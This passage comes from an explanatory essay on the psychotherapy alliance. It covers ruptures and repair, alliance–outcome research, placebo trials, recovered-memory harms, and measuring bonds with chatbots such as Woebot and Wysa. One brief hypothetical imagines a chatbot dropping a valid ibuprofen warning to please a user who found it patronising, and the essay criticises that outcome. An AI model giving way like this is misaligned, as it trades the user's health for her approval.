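A rupture is a breakdown in agreement on goals or tasks, or a strain in the bond. Safran and colleagues include minor tensions that patient and therapist may hardly notice. A patient with panic attacks and his therapist disagree about goals if he wants quick relief and she wants him to gain insight. They disagree about tasks if he wants to go over his childhood and she wants to work on the present. If he feels patronised, the bond is strained. *Examining the Roles of Goal, Task, and Bond in Therapeutic Alliance Ruptures*, an analysis of 221 client records from a training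 clinic, found that disagreement over goals or tasks was more likely than a weakened bond to result in a rupture.

Muran, Eubanks and Wallner Samstag (2022), in *Rupture in a Wicked and Wonderful World*, distinguish two kinds of behaviour during a rupture. In a withdrawal, someone moves away from the other person or hides part of their own experience. They may go silent, change the subject, talk in abstractions or grudgingly accept a suggestion to avoid conflict. This protects the relationship, but they give up their own wishes to do so. In a confrontation, someone moves against the other person by criticising or trying to control them, asserting their own wishes to the detriment of the relationship. Patients and therapists can both behave in either way.

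Safran and colleagues describe a withdrawal by Liz, a 26-year-old woman with a history of depression and relationships with domineering men. She seemed receptive to therapy and talked about important matters. But the therapist noticed he kept asking her concrete questions to keep the conversation running smoothly, and he began to wonder whether she felt much about what she was saying.

A confrontation is easier to notice. *Confessions of a New York rupture researcher* (Muran, 2019) describes a young woman who arrived excited because the singer M.I.A. had raised her middle finger during the Super Bowl half-time show. When her therapist hadn't heard about it, she told him she should have expected that, since he didn't care about the things that mattered to her.

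### How researchers detect ruptures

The simplest way to find a rupture is to ask the patient and therapist. On the Post-Session Questionnaire, both report whether there was any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement between them, and how tense or upset they felt. Therapists report more ruptures than patients do. Safran and colleagues review one study of 30 patients in which therapists reported ruptures in 43 per cent of sessions and patients in 19 per cent. Patients may not notice a rupture, or may not want to admit to one.

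Researchers can also infer ruptures from falls in a patient's alliance scores. In a study of 44 patients, a rupture was a fall of at least one point on the Working Alliance Inventory, and a repair was a return to within a quarter of a point of the earlier score in three to five sessions. Half of the patients had at least one rupture followed by a repair. Other teams have counted any fall, or compared each score with the patient's own average. Partly because the definitions differ, estimates of how many patients have a rupture range from 25 to 68 per cent. End-of-session scores can also miss a rupture that the therapist has already repaired, and if patients give full marks every week out of politeness, their scores will never fall.

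Observers find many more ruptures than patients report. In a study of 151 sessions with five patients, the patients reported ruptures in 42 per cent of sessions, while judges reading the transcripts found signs of them in 77 per cent. The patients' reports and the judges' findings were not significantly associated, so the judges weren't simply adding milder cases to the ones that patients had noticed.

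The best-known observer method is the Rupture Resolution Rating System, or 3RS. Trained coders divide a recorded session into five-minute segments and look for markers of withdrawal, such as minimal answers or deference, and of confrontation, such as complaints about the therapist. They rate each segment from 1, for no rupture, to 5, for a very significant rupture. Iovoli and colleagues had four graduate students code the first three regular sessions of 64 patients. They counted any segment rated 2 or more, a lower threshold than the 3 given to a clear "textbook" rupture. The coders agreed reasonably well (a reliability of 0.72) and found more withdrawals than confrontations. Their method could not show how many ruptures occurred within a segment.

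Coding this sensitive may pick up strains too slight to matter. Studies using the 3RS and a similar Italian system found withdrawal in every session, so its presence alone can't distinguish a failing therapy from a good one. Confrontations appeared in 43 to 91 per cent of sessions, and Muran reports that only confrontations, as measured by the 3RS, predicted how patients fared. Coders can also miss resentment that a patient hides well.

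### How a therapist repairs a rupture

Repair usually starts when the therapist or patient acknowledges, openly or tacitly, that something has gone wrong. A brief clarification is often enough. The therapist might explain what she meant by a remark, correct her misunderstanding of what the patient said, or tell him that his reaction makes sense, for example by saying she can see how her comment came across as criticism.

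Muran and colleagues describe three ways a therapist can renegotiate a task or goal that is causing trouble. If she notices that the patient is reluctant to do an exercise in facing his fear, she can quietly change it to one he will accept. If he hasn't filled in his record of negative thoughts, she can ask what got in the way. He might say that he sees no point in it, and the two can then devise a form of self-monitoring that makes sense to him. Or she can acknowledge his irritation, explain better why the record is useful, and agree with him on the original task.

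Some ruptures need more exploration. The therapist points out what is happening in the relationship and asks the patient about it, a technique called metacommunication. They then explore how each of them feels and what each contributed. If the patient becomes anxious and avoids the subject, they talk about that too, since he may fear that the therapist will reject him. The aim is to find the need behind the rupture. A patient who withdrew may eventually say plainly that an exercise isn't helping, and one who attacked may say that he felt hurt.

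Liz's therapist told her that he kept asking questions so that things would go smoothly between them, and that this might stop her talking about what mattered most to her. She asked what he thought. He said that each of them seemed to be asking the other to take the lead, and she replied that he was in charge because he was the doctor. It emerged that she wanted to know exactly what he expected so that she would not disappoint him. In the next session she began to talk about the men she had submitted to and then resented.

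Muran's patient cut off her therapist's first attempt to understand her. After a silence, he admitted that he was hesitant to say anything. She seemed to draw back, and when he asked about this, she said she was anxious about how he would react to her anger. He acknowledged that he had disappointed her, and encouraged her to say more about the anxiety before returning to the disappointment. She then told him that he sometimes failed to take seriously what was important to her. Her confrontation had turned into a withdrawal within minutes, and an apology for not knowing about the half-time show would not have addressed her fear or her complaint.

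Clinicians whom Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018) consulted thought that pointing out patterns in a patient's behaviour was less effective during a rupture than in later sessions. For example, a patient who has just complained that his therapist is not listening may take a remark about his habit of complaining as proof that he is right. Safran and colleagues add that therapists can do harm by frequently linking events in the session to the patient's other relationships.

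This guidance rests largely on clinical experience and small studies of how repairs unfold. In *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training*, Boswell, Constantino and colleagues (2024) list some core strategies: inviting the patient to discuss the problem, exploring and validating his experience of it, and taking at least partial responsibility. They acknowledge that the field lacks precise evidence on which strategy works for which kind of rupture.

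### Whether repair improves outcomes

Patients who go through ruptures tend to do somewhat worse. *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, July 2026), the first meta-analysis of this relationship, found a correlation of −0.21 between ruptures and good outcomes. It included only studies that measured ruptures directly, through questionnaires or observers, which left four studies with 301 patients. Twelve of its 18 results came from a single study of 44 young people with borderline personality disorder. In that study, patients with more ruptures in a late session did better on social adjustment but worse on the severity of the disorder. The average of −0.21 is therefore a rough estimate, and it doesn't show that ruptures cause poor outcomes, since patients who are already doing badly may have more to complain about.

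Patients tend to do better in treatment when ruptures in the alliance are repaired. Safran and colleagues pooled three studies with 148 patients and found a correlation of 0.24 between having a rupture that was later repaired and doing well in treatment. Eubanks, Muran and Safran (2019) pooled 11 studies with 1,314 patients and found a correlation of 0.29, which accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in outcome. The margin of error for this correlation was wide, from 0.10 to 0.47.

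Repair may not explain all of this correlation. The three studies in the 2011 analysis identified repairs from alliance scores that fell and then recovered. A patient whose depression is lifting may rate everything more favourably, including his therapist, and his recovering score would then look like a repair. Stronger alliances also go with better outcomes in general, so some of the correlation may come from ending up with a good alliance, whether or not the therapist did anything to restore it.

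*Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (Drug and Alcohol Findings, 2018) raises the possibility that patients gain more from a repaired rupture than from having none. That would fit the idea that people learn from surviving a disagreement. But the 2019 analysis can't test this, because it compared patients whose ruptures were repaired with patients whose ruptures were not, rather than with patients who had no rupture. Babl and colleagues did not examine repair.

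The most direct test is to train therapists in repair and see whether their patients do better. The results are disappointing. In the eight studies that Safran and colleagues pooled, the patients of trained therapists improved a great deal during treatment, but many patients improve over time anyway. In the seven studies with a comparison group, the correlation between training and outcome was 0.15. After they removed one small study, which had compared 11 treated patients with 10 on a waiting list, the correlation fell to 0.11 and was barely statistically significant.

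Eubanks, Muran and Safran later analysed six studies that compared trained therapists with others. They again found a correlation of 0.11, but this time it could easily have arisen by chance (margin of error −0.09 to 0.30). Training seemed to help more when treatment was brief, when it was closer to cognitive behavioural than psychodynamic therapy, and when fewer patients had personality disorders. Six studies are too few to establish these differences, but further research could test them.

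Training therapists in repair could fail to help patients even if repair works, because some programmes may not make therapists much better at it. In one large project that Safran and colleagues discuss, therapists' skills deteriorated in some respects after training, and most did not reach basic competence in the therapy. Therapists who repair ruptures well may also be good at other things that help their patients, and a course in repair may not teach those.

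### Why easy agreement can be a bad sign

A smooth relationship isn't necessarily a good alliance. Bordin remarks in a footnote that prison staff and inmates typically reach an understanding to get through their time together with as little upset as possible. They agree on a goal and on how to behave, but nobody is trying to reform anyone. A patient and therapist could slip into a similar arrangement, in which the patient talks pleasantly for an hour a week and the therapist never mentions the patient's drinking.

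Some patients also agree too readily. In a 1994 study, Muran and his co-authors found that patients whose difficulties with others came from being too friendly and submissive reported better early alliances. He later asked whether patients' reports measure "alliance or compliance". Liz might have given her therapist high ratings in the weeks when she was trying to work out what he wanted to hear.

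Grudging agreement counts as a withdrawal, so a patient who agrees to everything may be in the middle of a rupture. Patients need to feel free to object, but Safran and colleagues warn that they often hide negative feelings about therapy because they fear the therapist's reaction, and advise therapists to watch for subtle signs of trouble and raise the matter themselves. When a patient does complain, the therapist should listen without becoming defensive and accept responsibility for her part in the problem, rather than blame him for misunderstanding.

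A therapist can accept responsibility for her part in a rupture without giving way. Muran and colleagues say that neither patient nor therapist should take full responsibility for a rupture. Therapists can appease too, and one who abandons every exercise a patient dislikes is withdrawing by the same definition. If the woman who is afraid of lifts says that the last ride was too much, her therapist can admit to rushing her, suggest a shorter ride and explain again why the rides matter. If the therapist agreed to give up the rides just to restore good feeling, the woman might like her more but still avoid lifts.

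A similar strain could arise if Ana answered her chatbot's warning by saying that she had taken ibuprofen for years and found the advice patronising. Ideally, the chatbot would admit that it should have asked about this first, then ask how much she takes and how often, and repeat the warning. If it apologised and withdrew the warning instead, Ana might well rate their bond more highly that evening.

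## What the alliance predicts and what it says about the therapist

A higher rating from Ana would not protect her kidneys. Patients can misjudge therapists too, but their ratings carry some information, because those who report a better alliance tend to finish treatment in better health. Researchers largely agree on this link but disagree about what causes it and how much it reveals about the therapist.

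### How much the alliance predicts

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 295 studies from four decades of research, found a correlation of 0.278 between alliance and outcome. The margin of error is narrow, from 0.256 to 0.299, and only 2 per cent of the samples showed a negative correlation.

The alliance accounts for 8 per cent of the variation in outcome, a figure found by squaring the correlation. Suppose a researcher divides 200 patients into two equal groups by how strong they rate their alliance. If alliance and outcome both follow a bell curve, about 59 of the 100 patients with stronger alliances will finish in the better half for outcome, compared with about 41 of the 100 with weaker alliances. A good alliance improves a patient's chances, but many patients who have one still do badly.

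The other 92 per cent of the variation in patients' results reflects imprecision in the questionnaires and everything else that affects those results, such as how ill patients were at the start, what treatment they had and whether they lost a job halfway through. "Accounts for" describes a correlation, which leaves open whether the alliance itself affects results.

The correlation varied little between types of therapy, from 0.20 for cognitive behavioural therapy to 0.28 for interpersonal therapy, after adjustments that lowered most of the figures slightly. It was weaker for patients with substance use disorders (0.14) and eating disorders (0.15). Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain. One reason may be that the studies used 39 different measures of the alliance, and even the best-established measures share less than half their variation.

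The correlation between alliance and outcome also depended on when researchers measured the alliance. It was 0.22 in the first five sessions and 0.30 near the end of treatment. Two things measured at nearly the same time usually correlate more closely, and a patient in his last week knows whether therapy has worked, which may affect what he says about his therapist. The early figure is the better guide to what a new alliance predicts, and it corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

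Flückiger and colleagues separately analysed treatment by internet, email, video and telephone, where many researchers had expected the alliance to matter less. In 23 samples with 1,178 patients, the correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.275, almost the same as in person, though with a wider margin of error (0.205 to 0.344). Most of these patients had a human therapist guiding them, so the result shows that the alliance can predict outcome even when patient and therapist are not in the same room.

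### Whether the alliance causes improvement

Some psychologists, including Robert DeRubeis, have argued that the alliance may be largely a by-product of successful treatment.

1. Many patients improve in the first few sessions, and those who do tend to have better final outcomes.
2. Patients who feel better think more highly of their therapist and of the exercises they are doing.
3. Researchers usually measure the alliance after several sessions, when some of the improvement has already happened.
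4. So the alliance could predict the final outcome without contributing to it.

Good evidence supports the first premise. One meta-analysis found that patients who responded early finished about 0.8 standard deviations better off than those who did not. The third premise is a fair description of common practice. The second is plausible, and later studies have tested it.

A related argument is that sociable or only mildly ill patients may form better alliances and recover more easily, even if alliance and recovery don't affect each other.

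One way to test both arguments is to adjust for the suspected causes and see whether the correlation shrinks. In the 2018 analysis, 66 studies reported the correlation both with and without adjustments for factors such as patients' characteristics at intake and their early improvement. The average was 0.25 without the adjustments and 0.22 with them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to 60 samples with 6,061 participants. Some studies had adjusted for intake characteristics, some for what happened during treatment, such as how competently the therapist followed the method, and some for both. The correlations stayed between 0.23 and 0.31.

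These results make it unlikely that the traits researchers measured explain most of the correlation, but they don't rule out unmeasured traits. Baldwin, Wampold and Imel (2007) point out in *Untangling the Alliance-Outcome Correlation* that if a good alliance in the first three sessions causes early improvement, adjusting for that improvement removes part of the effect researchers are trying to measure.

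Comparing each patient with himself avoids part of the problem, since stable traits cannot explain why his alliance is better one week than another. For *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2020), Flückiger, Rubel and colleagues obtained session-by-session ratings from 17 datasets in nine countries, with 5,350 participants, and analysed the first seven sessions in the same way for each. Their main model was, in simplified form:

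next session's symptoms = β₁ × this session's alliance + β₂ × this session's symptoms + error

Each quantity is the patient's deviation from their own average, in units of their own standard deviation. The coefficient β₁ shows whether a better alliance than usual tends to come before milder symptoms than usual, after controlling for how severe the symptoms already were.

The estimated effect was −0.065, with a margin of error from −0.092 to −0.038. Suppose that Maria's anxiety score typically varies by 4 points from one session to the next. If her alliance is one standard deviation above its usual level this week, the model predicts that her anxiety will be about a quarter of a point lower next week. That is a tiny change, though such gains could build on one another over a course of treatment.

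The team also tested whether symptoms predict the alliance. When patients arrived with symptoms one standard deviation worse than usual, they rated the alliance 0.148 standard deviations lower at the end of the session. So the second premise of the by-product argument, that feeling better improves the alliance, is probably true. But the alliance also predicts later symptoms after adjusting for how the patient was already feeling, which we wouldn't expect from the by-product argument alone.

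The figure of −0.148 is more than twice the size of −0.065, but this doesn't show that symptoms affect the alliance more than the alliance affects symptoms. About 50 minutes separated the symptom rating from the alliance rating, while about a week separated the alliance rating from the next symptom rating. Patients also supplied both ratings, so a run of good days outside therapy could have improved both. Flückiger and colleagues describe an upward spiral in which improvements in the alliance and in symptoms reinforce each other. The alliance was a weaker predictor for patients with severe symptoms, who presumably most needed to improve.

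Research on obsessive-compulsive disorder is less favourable to the alliance. Therapists usually ask patients to face what they fear, for example by touching a door handle and then not washing. A 2022 review, *The therapeutic alliance in cognitive-behavioral therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder*, reports that the recent studies with the most frequent ratings found no influence of the alliance on symptoms. In three others, patients with better alliances did improve more, but only because they did more of these exposure tasks. In those studies the alliance seems to have helped by getting patients to do something unpleasant, which it might equally have done if the task had been no help to them.

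No experiment has settled whether the alliance causes recovery. Flückiger and colleagues argue that researchers cannot randomly assign some patients to a good alliance and others to a bad one, both for ethical reasons and because patient and therapist have to create the alliance together. On the available evidence, the alliance probably contributes modestly to recovery and recovery improves the alliance in turn.

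### What a good alliance reveals about the therapist

Even if alliances help people recover, a patient's good alliance might depend more on him than on his therapist. Researchers try to separate the patient's contribution from the therapist's by studying therapists who each treat several patients. For example, two invented therapists, Dr Adler and Dr Bell, might each treat three patients.

| Therapist | Patients' alliance ratings | Average rating | Patients' improvement | Average improvement |
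|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 13, 10, 13 | 12 |
| Bell | 5, 4, 3 | 4 | 7, 4, 7 | 6 |

Adler's patients generally give higher ratings than Bell's, but patients of the same therapist also differ. In this example, the difference between the therapists accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in the six ratings, and differences among each therapist's patients account for the other 40 per cent.

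Across all six patients, alliance and improvement correlate strongly, at 0.70, but within each caseload the correlation is zero. Adler's least enthusiastic patient improved as much as her most enthusiastic one. Of the two patients who gave a rating of 5, the one who saw Adler improved by 13 points and the one who saw Bell by 7. A patient here would do well to find a therapist whom other patients rate highly, and could ignore how his own alliance compared with theirs.

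Baldwin and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. They studied 331 patients of 80 therapists at American university counselling centres. The patients rated the alliance before their fourth session. The outcome was a distress score from 0 to 180, so a negative coefficient means that a better alliance went with less distress. Between therapists, the coefficient was −0.33. After adjusting for initial distress, patients of a therapist whose average alliance was one standard deviation above the mean finished 5.8 points less distressed than patients of a therapist at the mean. Among patients of the same therapist, the coefficient was only −0.08 and could easily have been chance.

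The team took this as indirect evidence against the by-product argument. They reasoned that if early improvement produced good alliances, the patients in each caseload who improved most early on should have reported the best alliances and finished in the best health. They found no such link. But they also offer another explanation, which weakens the inference. Some people rate all their relationships generously, and others are critical of everyone. These habits would obscure the link within a caseload whether the alliance caused improvement or resulted from it, and would partly cancel out in a therapist's average.

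Del Re, Flückiger and colleagues (2021), in *Examining Therapist Effects in the Alliance–Outcome Relationship*, approached the question indirectly by dividing the number of patients by the number of therapists in each of 152 studies. Differences between therapists can contribute fully to the correlation between alliance and outcome when each therapist treats one patient, but not at all when a single therapist treats everybody. If these differences matter to the correlation, the ratio should therefore help predict its size. It did, even after the team controlled for who made the ratings, how the alliance was measured and several other differences between studies.

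Mad in America, a website often critical of psychiatry, quotes their conclusion that variation between therapists is "more relevant than patient variability" for outcomes. This claim is weaker than Baldwin's result suggests, since differences between one therapist's patients could also matter. It is also based on comparing studies, and a trial with four therapists may differ from one with forty in ways the team did not record.

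*A relational perspective on the association between working alliance and treatment outcome* (2018) reached the opposite conclusion, using data from 1,096 patients and 91 therapists in Swedish primary care. Only 7.1 per cent of the variation in patients' ratings of the alliance lay between therapists, a share not statistically distinguishable from zero. Therapists differed much more in how they rated their own alliances, with 45 per cent of the variation lying between therapists. How a patient's alliance compared with those of the therapist's other patients predicted the patient's outcome better than the therapist's average alliance did.

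In 2009, Baldwin joined David Marcus and Deborah Kashy in reanalyzing the American sample with a different statistical model. They found better outcomes among patients whose therapists generally formed strong alliances, and also among patients whose alliance was stronger than their therapist's usual one. If data from the same 331 patients can support either answer about differences within caseloads, the original null result deserves little weight.

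Coyne, Constantino and colleagues (2021), in *Therapist-Level Moderation of Within- and Between-Therapist Process–Outcome Associations*, counted eight earlier studies. Three had found that the alliance predicted outcome both between therapists and within caseloads, three only between therapists, and two only within caseloads. Their own study of 212 patients and 42 therapists found this link only between therapists. They suspect that the strength of the link within a caseload depends on the therapist. In their data, it was stronger for therapists who were humble about their skill at forming alliances.

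Even when therapists do differ, one patient's rating is a poor way to tell them apart. If 7.1 per cent of the variation in single ratings lies between therapists, then the share that lies between them in averages of n ratings is:

n × 0.071 ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.071)

This gives 23 per cent for the average of four patients' ratings and 79 per cent for the average of fifty. So a clinic with fifty ratings for each therapist could compare them fairly well, as long as it gave them similar patients. Anyone comparing chatbots would need to average over users in the same way. A patient who has only his own good alliance to go on knows rather little about whether his therapist is better than another.

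Therapists differ in their results. Wampold and Brown (2005), in *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists*, studied 6,146 patients of roughly 581 therapists and attributed about 5 per cent of the variation in outcome to the therapist. Therapists' age, experience and professional degree explained little of this difference, so they are little help in finding a good therapist. Johns and colleagues, in *A systematic review of therapist effects*, confirm that therapists differ but find that the size of the difference varies widely from one setting to another.

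### Therapy as a form of influence

If being a good therapist partly means getting patients to do things, therapy looks like a kind of persuasion. Jerome Frank, the Johns Hopkins psychiatrist whose group studied patients' expectations, argued this in *Persuasion and Healing*, first published in 1961. He compared psychotherapists with shamans, faith healers, religious revivalists and the interrogators who practised "thought reform" in Communist China.

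Frank thought demoralisation, as well as symptoms, leads people to seek therapy, and that all effective therapies restore their morale with the same few ingredients. The patient has an emotionally charged, confiding relationship with a helper, in a setting he associates with healing. The helper offers an explanation of the patient's troubles, and the two carry out a procedure that follows from it. Frank called the explanation a "myth" because it has to convince the patient but need not be true.

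Some later evidence fits this account. Coyne and colleagues found that patients who were more hopeful that treatment would work improved more than other patients of the same therapist, but patients with better alliances did not. Baldwin and colleagues also draw on Frank to explain why some therapists form better alliances than others. In their view, a therapist who gives patients a coherent explanation of their problems makes them more hopeful, and hopeful patients agree more readily on goals and tasks.

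Stanley Strong offered a more mechanical account in a 1968 article, *Counseling: An Interpersonal Influence Process*. He drew on laboratory research on persuasion, which had found that people are more likely to change their opinions when they see the speaker as expert, trustworthy and attractive, meaning likeable or similar to themselves.

Suppose a counsellor tells a client that his drinking is damaging his marriage. If the client disagrees, the conflict is uncomfortable, and he can relieve the discomfort by changing his mind. But he could also decide that the counsellor is a fool, tell himself that the matter is trivial, try to change the counsellor's mind, or find a friend who drinks as much as he does. Strong advised counsellors to begin by building their standing with the client and his involvement in the problem, so that he would find it harder to dismiss the counsellor or the problem,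 and then to use the resulting influence to help him change.

In Strong's model, a counsellor's influence depends entirely on how the counsellor *seems*, so diplomas on the wall and a confident manner would help an incompetent counsellor as much as a good one. Frank's account is similar, because a false explanation can raise morale if the patient believes it. Both therefore favour the susceptibility hypothesis, though not a cynical version of it, since both men thought the influence usually did patients good.

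### When the bond works without a specific treatment

If Frank was right, a good relationship should help even when the treatment is a sham. A large trial by the US National Institute of Mental Health let researchers check this. It randomly assigned people with depression to cognitive behavioural therapy, interpersonal therapy, the antidepressant imipramine or a placebo pill. Patients on either pill also saw a psychiatrist for 20 to 30 minutes a week, who monitored them and offered support and encouragement but no formal psychotherapy.

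Janice Krupnick and her colleagues reported in 1996 on 225 of these patients. Trained raters had scored the alliance from videotapes of their sessions. A better alliance went with a better outcome in all four groups, and the link was no weaker for patients taking the placebo. An alliance can evidently predict recovery even when patients receive neither an active drug nor a recognised psychotherapy. But the raters had scored the patient's and the clinician's contributions separately, and only the patient's predicted outcome. That is hard to reconcile with Baldwin's finding, though the clinicians in this trial were carefully selected and trained, so they may have been too alike for their differences to show.

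Kevin McKay, Zac Imel and Bruce Wampold (2006) later reanalysed the results of the 112 patients who had taken either imipramine or the placebo under nine psychiatrists, and found that the psychiatrists differed in their results. The psychiatrist accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in patients' own ratings of their depression, and the drug for about 3 per cent. The most effective psychiatrists got better results with the placebo than the least effective got with imipramine. With only nine psychiatrists, these percentages are rough.

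Ted Kaptchuk and his colleagues randomised the practitioner's manner, which came closer to the experiment that alliance researchers consider impossible. In their 2008 trial, 262 people with irritable bowel syndrome either stayed on a waiting list or had three weeks of sham acupuncture, with needles that did not pierce the skin. The practitioner kept conversation to a minimum with some of the treated patients, but spent 45 minutes with others at the first visit, listened attentively, expressed sympathy and spoke confidently about the treatment.

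After three weeks, 28 per cent of patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44 per cent of those who had sham acupuncture from a businesslike practitioner and 62 per cent of those who had it from a warm one. Both acupuncture groups had the same sham treatment, so the practitioner's manner must have produced the difference between them. The trial can't separate the effect of warmth from that of confidence or the extra time, and three weeks is too short to show whether the relief lasted.

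These patients' improvement was real, because irritable bowel syndrome is largely a matter of pain and discomfort, and they felt less of both. A warm manner is part of good treatment for such a condition, but their relief was no reason to think that the needles worked.

However, patients can feel better without being better. Kaptchuk also worked on a 2011 trial, led by Michael Wechsler, in which people with asthma received a real inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment on different visits. About half of patients reported improvement after the real inhaler, and nearly as many after the placebo or the sham acupuncture, compared with a fifth after no treatment. But a standard measure of lung function improved by 20 per cent after the real inhaler and by only about 7 per cent after each of the other three. The trial did not vary the practitioners' warmth, but it shows why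 a patient's satisfaction can't replace a measurement, since someone with asthma who relied on how he felt might go without a drug that opens his airways.

### When the bond does harm

In the 1980s and 1990s, some therapists in North America and Britain believed their patients' troubles came from childhood abuse the patients had forgotten. They used hypnosis, guided imagery and dream interpretation to bring the memories back. Child abuse is common, and people sometimes go years without thinking about it, but these techniques can also produce detailed memories of things that never happened.

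The psychologist Elizabeth Loftus describes one such patient in *Creating False Memories* (1997). Nadean Cool, a nurse's aide in Wisconsin, went to a psychiatrist in 1986 for help coping with a traumatic event in her daughter's life. Under hypnosis and other suggestive techniques, she came to believe that she had belonged to a satanic cult, had eaten babies and had more than 120 personalities. She eventually concluded that the memories were false and sued. The case was settled in 1997 for $2.4 million.

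Her case was extreme, but broadly similar therapy was not rare. Lawrence Patihis and Mark Pendergrast surveyed 2,326 US adults for a 2019 article. Nine per cent said a therapist had raised the possibility of repressed memories of abuse, and 5 per cent said they had recovered such memories in therapy. A survey can't show how many of the memories were false.

Many patients stayed with these therapists while their lives got much worse. Washington State's compensation program for crime victims paid for some of this treatment, and in 1996 Loni Parr, a nurse at the program, reviewed 30 claims. Three of the patients had thought about suicide before their first recovered memory, and 20 did afterwards. Twenty-five had jobs before treatment, but only three were still employed three years into it. All 30 were still in therapy three years after the first memory. The review had no comparison group, and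 some of these patients may have been getting worse for other reasons.

The tracking hypothesis predicts that a bond will weaken when the helper is doing harm, but two things could have prevented that here. Some therapists told patients that they would have to feel worse before they felt better, so a patient who deteriorated could take it as a sign of progress. Some patients also broke off contact with parents and siblings whom they now believed to be abusers, and lost the people most likely to question the treatment. Nobody measured the alliance in these cases, so any claim about its strength is an inference. But the treatment had all of Frank's ingredients, including a confiding relationship, an explanation that the patient found convincing and a procedure that followed from it.

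Recovered-memory therapists mostly meant well. Other therapists have used the bond for their own ends, most notoriously by starting sexual relationships with patients. Kenneth Pope and Valerie Vetter (1991) asked psychologists about their patients who had been sexually involved with a previous therapist. The psychologists described 958 such patients and judged that 90 per cent had been harmed. Fourteen per cent had attempted suicide. These figures probably overstate the average harm, because they cover only people who later saw another therapist and told that therapist what had happened.

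A therapist who exploits a patient may give her more time and affection than an honest one would, and she may rate their bond very highly while the exploitation is happening. Professional codes forbid these relationships even when the patient says she wants them, and leave enforcement to licensing boards and supervisors. This rule makes sense only if a patient's feelings about her therapist don't reliably indicate whether she is safe with him.

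### Collaboration and compliance

Defenders of the alliance can reply that a patient who does as he is told has only complied, whereas Bordin's definition requires patient and therapist to *agree*. Baldwin and colleagues adopt a description of the alliance as "collaborative, purposive work", and add that it can't be reduced to the patient's experience of it. On this view, a patient may adore his therapist and still have hardly any alliance with them.

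Flückiger and colleagues illustrate the difference with a conversation from a man's fifth session of therapy for generalised anxiety. The man said he trusted his therapist, as the expert, to show him the best way to get over his worries. The therapist thanked him but said they needed a common understanding of how to proceed. The man then admitted he found the diary of his thoughts "damned silly". After some joking about his wilder days before he married, he said he was afraid of what an honest look at that side of himself might lead to. The therapist asked whether his wife was reading the diary. The man had thought of discussing it with her but was no longer sure he should.

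Because the therapist didn't just accept the man's deference, he learned why the task was going badly and could adapt it. Otherwise he might have received a completed diary with everything important left out. The client influenced the therapist as well as the reverse, which Strong's model of a counsellor acting on a client largely leaves out. Flückiger and colleagues stress that a strong alliance often comes from negotiation, and that agreement doesn't mean either person automatically accepts what the other proposes.

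The distinction between negotiation and deference is a good one, but the usual questionnaires are bad at detecting it. A patient who reached a shared plan by arguing with his therapist and a patient who has never questioned anything can both give the highest rating to the statement that they and their therapist agree on what is important. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look at what happened when the patient objected.

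Some recovered-memory patients collaborated actively with their therapists. They kept journals, read books about repressed abuse and worked hard at a goal they sincerely shared with their therapists. By Bordin's definition, that could be a strong alliance. Negotiation protects a patient from working towards someone else's goals, but it protects him much less from a mistake that he and his therapist both believe. The people in the asthma trial could find out how well they were breathing by blowing into a machine that measured it. Nadean Cool would have needed evidence from outside the consulting room, and she relied on her therapist to tell her what the evidence meant.

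## Bonds with AI systems and what they predict

Most researchers who measure a bond with a chatbot borrow a questionnaire from psychotherapy and replace "therapist" with the program's name. Even in psychotherapy, these questionnaires poorly distinguish agreements that patient and therapist negotiated from those the patient simply accepted. Using them for chatbots adds another problem because some of the statements are about the therapist's feelings.

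### Asking whether a program likes its user

Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, gave the short Working Alliance Inventory to users of Woebot, an app that teaches techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy in brief daily chats. Users rated statements such as "I believe Woebot likes me" and "Woebot and I respect each other" from 1 to 5. A patient can be wrong about whether her therapist likes her, but it is less clear what would make the first statement true or false of Woebot. Users could all rate it 4 for different reasons. Some may believe that Woebot has feelings. Others may mean that its messages are friendly, or that whoever wrote them seems kind, and some may be playing along with a question that makes no literal sense to them.

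Users can also feel cared for while knowing they are talking to software. One person told Wysa, a similar app, "You don't have any emotions", and in the same message praised it for going out of its way to help others.

Woebot and Wysa themselves asked users the questions in the chat. A clinic would not normally have a therapist ask her own patients in person whether she cares about them. Kirk and colleagues cite early research showing that people are polite to machines, so politeness may have raised some of these ratings.

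A questionnaire's wording may create some of the feeling it is supposed to measure. Ashur, Saar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Exploring and validating themes of the eHealth Therapeutic Alliance Inventory* that a statement like "The program and I respect each other" can lead people to assume an emotional connection that isn't there. They analysed 64 parents' written answers to open questions about a digital course on handling difficult behaviour in young children. Nearly 80 per cent of the parents mentioned the course's exercises and techniques. None mentioned a bond with the program, though a questionnaire with that statement would have asked all of them about mutual respect. Over half did describe relating to the program in some way, and in interviews some parents spoke of feeling connected to the team behind the course or the presenter in its videos. The course was not a chatbot, so it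 gave parents less to bond with.

Some teams have written new scales. The Digital Working Alliance Inventory has six statements, two for each of Bordin's three parts of an alliance, and a scale for mobile apps has 25 statements on five dimensions. Ashur's team added a measure of how accountable a program makes users feel for doing the work. Malouin-Lachance, Capolupo and colleagues reviewed 28 studies in *Does the Digital Therapeutic Alliance Exist?* (2025) and knew of no standard way to define or assess an alliance between a chatbot and its user. Scores from different studies therefore often can't be compared.

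### Woebot, Wysa and Therabot

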